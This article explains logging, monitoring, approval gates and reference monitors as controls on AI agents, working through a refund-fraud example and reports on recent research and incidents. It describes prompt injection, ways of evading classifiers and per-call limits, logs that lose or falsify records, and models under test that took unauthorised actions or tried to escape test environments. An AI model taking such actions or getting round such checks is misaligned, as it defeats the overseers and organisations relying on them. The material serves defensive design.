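# Logging, monitoring and human review as conditions for deploying AI systems

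## What is recorded, checked and approved when an AI system acts

Logging, monitoring and human review are controls on AI systems that take actions as well as answer questions. A log is a stored, time-stamped record of events. A monitor is a program or model that checks activity, live or afterwards, and flags anything that looks wrong. Human review lets a person approve an action before it runs or stop one under way. The ideas are older than AI. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US standards institute NIST, calls for organisations to decide which events their systems log and to explain why those events would be enough for a later investigation.

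AI agents put new strain on these controls because the software picks its own next step. An agent is an AI model with tools at its disposal and permission to take a series of actions towards a goal. Behind it stand a provider, which develops or supplies the AI system, and a deployer, which puts it to use. Either can treat logging or review as good practice. Either can also make it a condition of admissibility, meaning that a deployment may not start, or may not continue, without it. (Lawyers use "admissibility" for a courtroom rule on evidence, which is a different thing.)

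### The path of a request

In a hypothetical example, a shop has a support agent that can read orders, issue refunds and send e-mail. The shop has told the agent to work through incoming messages, and one message leads it to propose a refund of 4,800 euros to a recently changed bank account.

The run begins when the shop's software sends the model a prompt containing the shop's instruction, the customer's message and a list of tools, with the form that each request must take. The model may first write out some visible reasoning in plain text. It then emits a tool call, which is a structured request for other software to act. Here the call contains the name of the refund tool, an order number, the amount and the account. No money has moved yet because, according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, "The model never runs anything on its own". The shop's code reads the request, calls the payment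 system and copies the answer into the next prompt. The model then either makes another call, perhaps to email the customer, or writes its final output. Engineers call the full record of a run, from prompts to outputs, a transcript.

The customer's message and the shop's instruction both reach the model as text, through the same channel. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying company agents, therefore treats everything an agent retrieves as untrusted and requires access checks that hold even when the model follows an instruction hidden in a message. The model also receives only a description of the tool and the result of its call, not the code that runs in between. If the payment system returns "accepted", the model has no other information about what the call did.

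Web search, web fetching and some code execution are exceptions because Anthropic runs these tools on its own servers. The deployer usually learns of these calls only after they finish, so its own code can't check them beforehand.

### What is visible at each layer

The interface layer is where prompts enter a model and its outputs leave it. There, a provider's screening program can read the customer's message, the visible reasoning and the proposed refund together. Providers keep this material for different lengths of time. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reports that, according to vendor documentation as of May 2026, OpenAI held abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, with zero retention as an option, while Google's Vertex AI had a standard period of 90 days. Visible reasoning is useful evidence, but Ansari cautions that it may not match the process that produced the action.

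The tool layer comes later, when a tool call is about to become an action on another system. A program at this point has the exact arguments, so it can compare an amount with a limit or an account with a list. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) places most live controls here, because someone can still inspect the action before it has any outside effect. However, a check at this layer often lacks the history of the case.

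That history belongs to the workflow layer, the business process around the action, including earlier steps, approvals and the people responsible. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference with an illustrative insurance case. A document parser finds three exceptions to the underwriting guidelines. The agent summarises them as "one material issue" and recommends that the insurer take the risk. A junior underwriter approves without the authority to do so, and then a senior colleague reviews all three exceptions and gives a valid approval. Before the cover starts, an inspector reports a fourth exception. A guard at the tool layer would still allow the call, because it is well-formed and the approval is genuine. Only a check with access to the whole case can find that the approval predates the inspector's report.

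In a scripted replay of 42 cases, the controller that Bhadane and colleagues propose caught 15 approvals that later events had made out of date. The comparison system was designed not to recheck approvals, so this result does not estimate a rate for real offices. They also acknowledge the limits of their own layer: "No layer can intervene on what it never sees." If an old program at the shop can send refunds straight to the payment system, checks on the agent's path will not catch them.

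For the 4,800-euro refund, the division looks like this:

| Layer | Visible | Out of view |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | The customer's message, the visible reasoning, the proposed call, and any result the shop sends back | Who owns the new account; the shop's refund rules, unless the prompt contains them |
| Tool | The amount, the order number, the account, the agent's permissions | The message behind the call, unless the shop passes it along; how the bank details came to change |
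| Workflow | The order's history, the date and origin of the account change, earlier refunds, who may approve such a sum | The model's reasoning, unless someone attaches the transcript; anything done outside the process |

An honest customer who switched banks last week and a thief with the customer's password could both lead to exactly the same tool call.

### Logging, monitoring, blocking, escalating and approving

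A company can easily install one of these and believe it has installed another. If the shop only logs, the 4,800 euros still go out, and the shop has a good record of it the next morning. NIST ties the choice of logged events to investigations after the fact, which is roughly what a log can support. *HGC* (2026), a design for keeping control of agents when a company changes supplier, describes a log-only mode that observes decisions and blocks none of them. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested governance software with an "observe" mode, which records a call that breaks the policy as a denial and then lets it run. A second field in the record shows that the call went ahead, so an auditor who read only the word "deny" would wrongly conclude that the call had been blocked.

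Monitoring adds a check on the recorded actions. The check can be a simple rule, such as flagging refunds above 1,000 euros, or a program like the one described in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), which compares an agent's sequence of calls and their arguments with its usual pattern. A flag does not stop an action by itself, and a monitor that reviews transcripts a day later can only flag refunds that have already been issued.

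Blocking stops an action without needing a person, but it can leave a record that omits the blocked attempt. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tries to send an e-mail, fails a policy check, rewrites the message and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the record holds only the e-mail that was sent, an auditor cannot tell whether it passed the first time or was rewritten to get around the policy.

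*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied harnesses, the programs that call tools on a model's behalf and record what happened. SWE-agent, a popular harness for coding agents, refuses a reply that contains several tool calls at once, and it saves neither the reply nor its own refusal. In one set of 28 runs, 19 had refusals missing from the record, for this or one other reason, yet those records looked complete and orderly. The remedy in *Agentic Behavior Engineering* is for the trace to keep both the proposal and the decision, whether the control point authorises the action, denies it or sends it for approval.

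Escalation means passing a flagged event to a stronger check or to a person who can stop the activity. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* assigns ambiguous or high-impact decisions to a human by default. Escalation doesn't have to delay the action. For example, an urgent alert sent to a shop's fraud desk a second after a refund is still an escalation. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, lists "pause" and "escalate" as separate interventions, alongside others such as narrowing an agent's permissions or rolling back an effect.

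An approval gate pauses execution until a named person says yes or no. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found such gates in 15 production systems, and calls them the only category of control that pauses the agent to leave a decision to a human. The word "approved" can be ambiguous, because software approves things too. A gateway that lets a refund through under a standing rule has authorised it, but *HGC* stresses that this is a different event from human consent. When the shop's log shows "approved" next to 4,800 euros, someone should ask who or what approved it.

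### From good practice to condition

Most of these measures are still recommendations. The current draft of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, says "there SHOULD always be a human in the loop", meaning a person able to deny tool calls. It also uses "should" for confirmation prompts and logs of tool use. In technical standards that word allows exceptions, and a developer could leave out the human and the log and still have a working product. The draft reserves "must" for duties such as validating inputs and controlling access.

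Older security practice is hardly stricter. The NIST control on logging failures, which CSF Tools' *AU-5* reproduces, requires an alert to staff when logging fails. An enhancement to the control also requires the system to shut down, but none of NIST's standard baselines includes it.

To enforce a logging requirement, a deployer has to decide what happens when the log is missing. Shaw tested a system in which a decision service receives each tool call, writes its decision to a database, and replies only once the entry is safely stored. If the service cannot store the entry, it returns an error. The agent's software can then fail closed, which means refusing an action when the check, the approver or the log is unavailable. Shaw crashed, froze and overloaded parts of this system in 70 runs, with 155,946 requests, and found no decision that had reached a client without a matching entry.

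A weaker configuration, in which the database confirmed entries before they reached the disk, lost the records of seven decisions that clients had already received. The tamper check still passed. It used a hash chain, in which each entry carries a fingerprint of the one before, so the remaining entries still matched after the newest ones were lost.

The strict version slows the system. Writing the entry took about 45% of the server's time per decision at low load, and a single customer organisation could sustain a median of 58.5 decisions per second on the laptop Shaw used. A support desk would hardly notice the slowdown, but it would notice refunds stopping whenever the log database does. This may be why the product ships with the opposite default, under which the call runs even if no answer comes, and the software records the gap. A deployer who never changes that setting follows good practice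 but has not made logging a condition for the system to act.

The condition can also apply later, at release. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose that code written by agents should not move towards production if the record of the agent's session is missing or fails verification. They describe the design but report no trial of it. This makes sense for software, since a bad change does little damage before release, but a refund takes effect as soon as it is issued.

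Some rules should not be enforced with a hard stop before the action. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* gives four tests for using one: the event must be observable beforehand, the rule must be clear enough to apply, the interruption must be tolerable, and later review must come too late to help. The shop's refund passes at least the first and last tests, since the call is visible before it runs and money is hard to get back. It is less obvious that the shop can write a clear rule about changed bank accounts. Law and contracts can also impose conditions, though *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) warns that a record can satisfy the letter of a logging duty and still be useless for human oversight.

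### What "witnessed" adds to "recorded"

An event is witnessed when something other than the system that acted has recorded or observed it, so that others can later rely on the account. Suppose the shop's agent software writes "refund approved by staff, 4,800 euros sent". That record may well be true, but if the software is faulty or someone has tampered with it, the same fault can affect both the action and the record of it. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) compares this to the problem notaries solve: "The actor is not a reliable narrator of its own actions." It proposes that the receiving service, here the payment company, sign a receipt for what it received.

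AI agent systems usually write their own records. Dai and colleagues audited sixteen agent frameworks and found that in all of them only the harness wrote the log. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) adds that most agents keep a simple log file, which a malicious tool can overwrite. Sealing the file helps protect it against later edits but doesn't prevent false entries. When Dai and colleagues made a harness leave out or invent content in 28 runs, its own hash chain still verified every time. Comparing the harness's record with a second ledger kept outside it exposed 64 of 66 deliberate alterations, with no false alarms on 84 clean records. The researchers made those alterations themselves, but they had fixed the rules of the comparison before the records existed, which makes the result hard to dismiss.

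Approvals also need evidence from outside the agent's own log. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes a hypothetical case in which a firm promises that a person approves every external e-mail. The agent's log shows a confirmation click in the chat window, and the mail gateway's log shows that the e-mail went out. But the authorisation server, which should hold the approval for that recipient and attachment, has no record of one. If the server's log is complete, the firm's promise is false, and the agent's log alone would not have revealed this.

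Records kept by an outside party also have gaps. Figuera concedes that an agent that calls no service generates no receipt. Zhao points out that no ledger can show what a person understood when they clicked "approve".

### Five views on where the effort belongs

Some people would screen at the provider's interface, where the message, the reasoning and the proposed tool call appear together. Others would check every tool call, because a refund harms nobody until it executes. Some want a named person to approve consequential actions before they run. Others would let most actions proceed while automated monitors review them and alert people to suspicious ones. Still others want less recording, because a full transcript of the shop's day also contains information about its customers.

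## The case for screening at the model provider's interface

Suppose the thief behind the 4,800-euro refund sends the same message to forty shops. Each shop sees one customer with one order. If all forty run their support agents on the same model, its provider receives all forty messages, and only the provider can notice that they match.

Anthropic has caught several real attacks only by looking across many requests over time, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is that interprets a safety report by the company. In such attacks, someone takes over a customer's account or API key (the secret string that lets software call the model) and uses it against the customer's own systems, staff or users. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) gives labels to groups that the company has observed abusing AI, in cases from December 2025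 to August 2026.

The provider can also keep its own record of events, separate from the deployer's logs. That record would still have contained the replies that Dai and colleagues found missing from a coding harness's logs, because the provider's machines produced them. The provider also has access to the model's internal activity as it generates text, which deployers who buy access over the internet never see. When someone finds a new way past the filters, the provider can retrain one filter and protect every customer who uses it, whereas deployers with their own rules would each have to update them.

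### How a classifier turns text into a refusal

A classifier is a program trained to sort text, here into harmful and harmless. It gives the text a score, and if the score is above a threshold the provider has set, the system refuses the request, cuts off the answer partway, or flags the account for someone to look at.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's version, which screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company's earlier system used one classifier on the prompt and another on the answer, and the second worked without access to the prompt. Attackers exploited this because some answers look harmless unless they are read with the prompt. The replacement processes the prompt first, then checks the answer in the context of that prompt, in batches as the model writes it.

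Running a second language model over every exchange takes a lot of computation, so the researchers first screen exchanges with a linear probe. The probe is a formula that multiplies the monitored model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to each word) by learned weights and adds up the results. Because the model computes its activations anyway, the probe adds almost no work. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the researchers estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of one), compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

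A probe that reacted to single words would constantly raise false alarms, so training averages its score over 16 tokens. Training also gives most weight to the passages that the probe scores highest for harm. Otherwise, the probe would learn to flag harmless openings because some exchanges that began that way later became harmful.

When the probe's score passes a first threshold, the exchange goes to a specially trained version of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and the system combines the two scores:

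$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Each *z* is a raw score, where zero means even odds and higher numbers mean that harm is more likely. If the probe gives an exchange 2 and the classifier gives it −3, the combined score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, slightly on the harmless side. Whether the user gets an answer then depends on where Anthropic has set the final threshold.

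Cunningham and colleagues ran the system alongside live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries.

### Error rates and costs

That 0.05% is the share of all queries that the system flagged, rightly or wrongly, not a false-alarm rate. At that rate, the system would flag 500 of a million queries. If only ten of the million were real attempts to get help with a weapon, at least 490 of the flags would be mistakes.

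Testers also attacked four versions of the system. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 test queries | Share of live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system: separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
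| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The fall in the extra compute needed for screening is the most convincing result. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the first version, reports that screening added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. If the older system in the table adds about the same, the newest one adds less than 1%. With so little extra compute, a provider has little excuse for screening only a sample.

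The security figures are less certain. The rate in the bottom row comes from a single vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, and one more would have doubled it, making it worse than the rates in the two rows above. Still, nobody found an attack that worked on all eight questions in an estimated 1,736 hours of trying, which counts in the system's favour. But experts working outside the bounty programme did find such attacks on the two-stage version that had no probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

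Refusals fell by less than Cunningham and colleagues suggest when they compare their 0.05% with 0.38% for the first version. The 0.38% was an increase in refusals measured on 5,000 conversations, or about 19 of them. In the table, which measures the systems on the same basis, the first version refused 0.073% of live queries, and the newest refuses slightly more than the two before it.

There is less evidence about missed attacks. About 1.4% of the attacks in a stored set of roughly 7,000 exchanges succeeded against the best probe working alone. The set was fixed in advance, so nobody could adapt an attack to the probe, as a real attacker would try to do.

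These numbers also predate Anthropic's newest models and describe an average user. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. WDBO reports that Anthropic's more recent models restrict a wide range of "dual-use" biology questions, which could serve either medicine or weapons. A biologist using one of these models is probably refused far more often than once in 2,000 queries.

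### After the flag

A classifier can block a request within moments, but later checks take longer. On the page for its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) keeps an October 2024 plan for slower programs to review the model's answers afterwards. An inexpensive model scans the answers and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one, and human reviewers handle the cases that need judgement. The flagged material can also be used to improve the filters. Anthropic tells users of its consumer products that it may use flagged chats to train models for its safety team.

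The provider can then close the account without proof of bad intent. Common Dreams reports that Anthropic shut down the accounts of several scientists as a precaution, including one who had used Claude in research on making bird flu more dangerous to mammals. Anthropic said it had found no concrete case of a scientist with nefarious aims, and that the work may well have been beneficial.

The most serious step a provider can take is to tell the police, which requires it to judge a person from text alone. OpenAI faced that decision in June 2025.

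### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two family members at home, then five children and a teacher at a secondary school, DW reported. About 25 other people were injured, according to police cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account about eight months before the attack and had not told the police.

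The detection had worked. In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had picked out the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to alert the police. They found a violation, but not the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI then required before referring a case to the police.

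OpenAI's decision not to contact the police was deliberate. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed its staff had considered doing so. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a law firm's critical summary of the press coverage, adds that roughly a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it. OpenAI argued that too many referrals could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced. That worry is reasonable for a company with hundreds of millions of users, since even a very small error rate would send police to many innocent people's homes.

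OpenAI has since loosened its criteria, which now allow for a user who may be dangerous without ever discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help to assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that if OpenAI discovered the June account today, it would report it under these criteria.

The timing is awkward for the company because, by O'Leary's account, the work with outside experts on the criteria began "several months ago", before the attack. The letter contains no mention of anyone reviewing older bans for cases that the new criteria would catch. A provider that changes its threshold for referrals has to review the decisions it made under the old one.

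The ban also had limited effect. After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI found a second ChatGPT account that its system for spotting repeat offenders had missed. The company promised to improve that system, set up a direct contact with Canadian police and periodically review the thresholds of its automated detection. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

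Nobody can know whether a call in June would have prevented the shooting. But the only measure OpenAI took by itself was to close an account, which did not affect the attacker's other account or warn anyone in Tumbler Ridge.

### 133 million exchanges without the filter

OpenAI's system at least detected the account. A provider can also fail to screen, as Anthropic disclosed in its *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August.

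From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted these people, and most of them could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Anthropic conceded that, before April 2026, someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of the vendors.

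The cause was a software setting that Anthropic had meant for internal use only. It switched off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have caught, so no suspicious exchange ever reached a reviewer. The filter was off for eleven months, and anyone watching the alerts during that time would have seen no sign of a problem.

The Next Web does not explain how Anthropic found the gap. An outside tip in April 2026 concerned a separate incident on the same platforms, in which a few contractors had obtained an API key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, again without the blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning of it.

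Anthropic could investigate the larger gap because it still had the raw transcripts. It ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every message people had sent in the affected period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the 62, along with 30 randomly chosen testing transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served both good and harmful ends.

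Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It still corrected its February risk report, which had not considered the feedback platforms, and raised the rating for that period from "very low" to "low". It also wrote that the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) agrees with that last worry, because such mistakes tend to last a long time and affect a lot of traffic. If someone claimed to have got around the classifiers, thezvi would think there was a good chance that they had found a route without one. Such a route existed during Anthropic's careful December 2025 trial, when tens of thousands of contractors had access to its models with no biological filter.

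Other gaps are deliberate. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company's generally released models have real-time classifiers against prohibited cyber activity, but that outside testers and some early partners get models with weaker safeguards so they can measure what a model can do. In the summer of 2026, models under such tests took unauthorised actions on real computer systems. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests live, but it generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

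The filters are still useful, but a deployer should ask for regular evidence that they ran on its own traffic, which is worth much more than a promise that they exist. A simple test would be to send, through every route into the model, a harmless request that the filter should catch, and check that it is refused and logged.

### Ordinary words, deleted data and downloaded models

Even a filter that never failed would probably let the 4,800-euro refund through, because a weapons classifier is not designed to flag a customer who asks for money in a new bank account. The provider could train a classifier for fraud, but with a threshold low enough to catch the thief, it would also block honest customers who had switched banks.

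Defenders of the provider's role can answer that classifiers can screen actions as well as words. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic built one that recognises when a model tries to break out of a test environment. It blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. That works because breaking out of a test is practically always wrong. The approach is harder to apply to a refund paid to a new account, which is usually fine, because the facts needed to judge it are in the shop's files.

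The better answer is the one about forty shops, because the provider can see that pattern and no single shop can. It is less clear what the provider should do next, because its customer is the shop, not the thief. Suspending the account would shut down the shop's whole support desk, even though the shop was the intended victim. A warning to the shop would be more useful, but someone at the provider would have to decide when a pattern is strong enough to pass on, a milder form of the decision OpenAI faced in June 2025. The shop would also need a way to hold the refund while it checked, and that check would be part of its own tools or workflow.

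To match forty messages, the provider must also have kept them, but some customers use zero retention, under which it doesn't store their data. A real-time classifier can still score these customers' text as it passes, but the provider can't compare it with last week's. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic is moving towards keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models for this reason, and expects some heavily regulated customers to leave over it.

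Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machine, with no provider between them and the model. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation only, but ai.rud.is considers the freely available GLM 5.3 equally capable. Whoever runs an open-weight model can add a filter such as a linear probe, which needs only the model's activations. The Gemma model in the cost estimate by Cunningham and colleagues, for example, is open-weight. However, whoever runs the model can also remove the filter. This hardly matters for a shop that wants protection, since it has every reason to keep the filter, but someone who wants help with a weapon can choose a model without one.

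## The case for checking every tool call

No money moves until a call reaches the shop's payment system, whichever model proposes the 4,800-euro refund and whatever text prompted it. Security engineers therefore want ordinary software with fixed rules to allow or block each call at that point.

Supporters of checking every tool call have evidence that models are poor judges of their own permissions. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, put 15 models through eight attack scenarios based on documented agent failures. Some models refused every attack, the most expensive refused half, and one refused only 38%. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, had a small open-weight model serve simulated airline customers, with the airline's booking rules in its prompt. Of the calls it made that changed data, 66.3% broke the rules, or 36.8% on a more lenient reading of when a customer has confirmed a change.

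### The reference monitor

The US Air Force had a similar problem half a century ago. It wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and any of them might write a program to get at files they weren't cleared to see. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) recommended a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the program's user may do.

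Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism. It must always be invoked, because any program that may skip it becomes part of the security system and needs the same scrutiny. It must be tamper-proof, since a check that an attacker can alter protects nothing. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, or nobody can know that it works in every case. A Honeywell operating system of the time was too large, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. It also failed the first requirement, because it suspended its memory check during much of the work it did for users.

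Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, named the first requirement complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They advised designers to start from no access and list what is allowed, because a mistake in such a list usually causes a refusal, which somebody notices, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through unnoticed. They also distrusted systems that save time by remembering an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. The insurance approval that an inspector's later report made out of date is a modern example of this problem.

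### A refund policy, line by line

An agent's tool calls are the accesses to check. An enforcement point intercepts each call and holds it while a decision point compares it with a written policy. The decision point returns allow, deny or require approval, and the enforcement point carries out that decision. In the system Shaw tested, the decision point is the decision service, and the enforcement point is a software library wrapped around each tool.

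The shop's policy could look like this:

```
issue_refund(order, amount, account):
    if order is not in the shop's records:         DENY
    if amount > paid(order) - refunded(order):     DENY
    if amount > 1000:                              REQUIRE APPROVAL
    if account is not the one on file:             REQUIRE APPROVAL
    otherwise:                                     ALLOW

any tool without a rule:                           DENY
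```

Suppose the customer paid 4,800 euros for the order and has had nothing back. The first two lines don't apply to the proposed refund, but the third does, so the refund waits for human review. For a refund of 400 euros, the decision point would next compare the account with the one on file. The accounts would match because the bank details on file had already changed, so the decision point would allow the call.

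The policy is reliable only if the facts it uses are accurate. The amount paid has to come from the payment records, because a customer can claim any amount in a message and the model may repeat it. The gate that Yu and colleagues built takes facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, so it ignores any statement by the model that the user has approved a transfer.

*Trident* (2026) ties payments to trusted records in a similar way. In its example, an agent must pay a caterer. A rule written before the agent reads any e-mail allows payment only to an account in the company's vendor records. When the agent looks up the caterer there, the monitor fills in the account and permits a single payment. An e-mail with a different account number can't change the rule. Any call that no task rule covers goes to the user.

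### Five refunds of 960 euros

The thief could avoid the shop's limit by asking for five refunds of 960 euros on the same order. Each is under 1,000 euros, goes to the account on file and stays within what the customer paid, so the policy allows all five. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) gives a banking example. One transfer of $4,800 is normal, but five in a row to the same destination are structuring, a type of fraud that splits a sum to stay below a threshold. A policy engine that judges each request separately cannot detect it.

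The remedy is to give the decision point a memory. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, set this out formally. The path so far, $P_i = (s_1, \ldots, s_i)$, is the series of steps that an agent has taken on a task. Each step records its type, what went in and what came out. The proposed next action, $s^*$, has a type and an input but no output yet. A policy is then a function

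$$\pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma) \to [0,1]$$

where *A* is the agent's identity and Σ is a record shared by all the organisation's agents. The result is the probability that the action would violate policy *j*. The same inputs must always give the same result, so that an auditor can reproduce the decision. To combine several policies, Kaptein and colleagues calculate

$$v_i = 1 - \prod_j (1 - \pi_j)$$

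which they interpret as the probability that the action violates at least one of them.

Suppose the shop has two such policies. The first adds up the month's refunds to an account, including the proposed one, and divides the total by 4,800. The second returns 0.5 if the account details changed in the past 30 days. The shop requires approval when the combined score is above 0.75.

| Refund | Total to the account | First policy | Second policy | Combined score | Answer |
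|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 960 euros | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Allow |
| Second | 1,920 euros | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | Allow |
| Third | 2,880 euros | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Require approval |

The thief gets 1,920 euros before the gate holds the third refund. If the requests were split between a chat agent and an e-mail agent, neither agent's path would contain all the refunds, so the total would have to come from Σ.

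Ordinary access control is a special case where the policy depends only on the agent and the type of action. It can determine whether the support agent may issue refunds at all, but not whether this refund is the third today. An instruction in the prompt isn't a policy in this sense, because it makes bad paths less likely but doesn't block any.

Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments, and the probabilities are the weak part of their scheme. The 0.5 in the example is arbitrary, and a real company's figure would be too until it had enough labelled records of past violations. The formula is strictly correct only if violations of the policies are independent, and they aren't when both policies react to the same suspicious account. Many small scores can also combine into a large one. Ten policies at 0.1 each give 0.65, which might stop an action that none of them would have stopped alone.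 Kyvvu, the company behind the authors' own policy engine, for now treats its scores as measures of seriousness rather than probabilities.

But Kaptein and colleagues expect the large majority of rules to need no probabilities, only yes-or-no tests on the history, such as whether a person has approved the action or the agent has reached a maximum number of steps. Software can answer these from a few running totals without rereading the whole path. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes FORGE, a reference monitor whose rules can depend on which messages led to a call and which approvals came before it. Yu and colleagues report that FORGE raised the share of successful trials from 58% to 98% on six selected customer-service tasks.

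### Keeping the decision out of the agent's reach

Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be tamper-proof is hard to meet if the check runs inside the agent's own software. Kodathala argues that an attacker who takes over that software also controls its permission checks. aiAuthZ therefore checks permissions on a separate machine for which the agent has no credentials, so the agent can neither read nor change the policy. It also links each call to a cryptographically signed message from a known user, so text merely presented as the owner's carries no authority.

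Security specialists call a set of systems under the same control a trust domain. Under the test in *External Admission Boundary for Pre-Execution AI Action Control* (B., 2026), an external admission boundary exists only if an action cannot begin until an authority outside the trust domain of the system carrying it out has allowed that exact action. The control must also fail closed, meaning that the action is blocked if the control stops working.

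The draft calls a control a "surrogate boundary" if the executing system can approve its own actions, or bypass or rewrite the control's decision, even when the control produces well-signed records. Audit logs and dashboards do not pass this test by themselves, and neither does human approval that the executing system can bypass.

The document is an individual Internet-Draft, not a standard. An independent researcher submitted it in May 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops internet standards. It expired on 17 November, and under its own notice it may be cited only as "work in progress".

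The test is still useful to a deployer. In Shaw's arrangement, the decision service is separate, but the library that consults it runs with the agent's software. If that software also held the key to the payment system and the agent could run its own code, the agent could make payments without consulting the decision service. The shop would then have a surrogate boundary, even if it had written its policy carefully. Kodathala addresses this by keeping such keys at the gateway, which adds them to a call only after allowing it.

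### Security and task completion in tests

Much of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does tasks such as paying bills while some of the material it reads contains an attacker's instructions. *Progent* (2025) combines general rules with rules that a language model writes for each task. NOMOS turns an organisation's written policy into fixed rules in advance. Yu and colleagues tested both on the same banking tasks with the same model.

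| | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Progent, rules written by a model | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

Both gates seem to have made the agent less useful when nobody was attacking, though with only 16 tasks the 8.3-point loss under NOMOS could be chance. Progent's sixteen remaining failures show why it matters where a rule comes from. Twelve of them came from two tasks, one of which was to pay a bill "like last month". That request doesn't name an account, so a rule derived from it can't identify the right one. The NOMOS rule, to pay only people the user has named or paid before, didn't depend on how the user phrased the request.

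Progent does better with rules written by people. *Bounded Agents* (2026) compared that version with its own system and recorded no successful attacks on either. Each completed about 60% of banking tasks and close to 90% of office tasks while under attack.

The airline results are more convincing than the banking ones, because the benchmark supplied the airline's policy. Yu and colleagues wrote the banking policy themselves and revised it once after seeing its effect on ordinary tasks. With the NOMOS gate in place, the share of the airline agent's changes that broke the rules fell from 66.3% to 2.6%, partly because the agent made only 116 changes instead of 353. But the share of runs that completed the task without breaking any of the rules checked also rose, from 32.4% to 47.6%. In a retail test, the agent made almost as many changes as before, and violations fell from 30.8% to 6.9%, with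 no significant change in task success.

A gate can help an agent finish its work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) explains that a forbidden change can leave the database in a state from which the agent can't complete the task. If a gate blocks the change, the agent can try something else. Yu and colleagues report that four simple hand-written checks raised one model's success rate on airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%.

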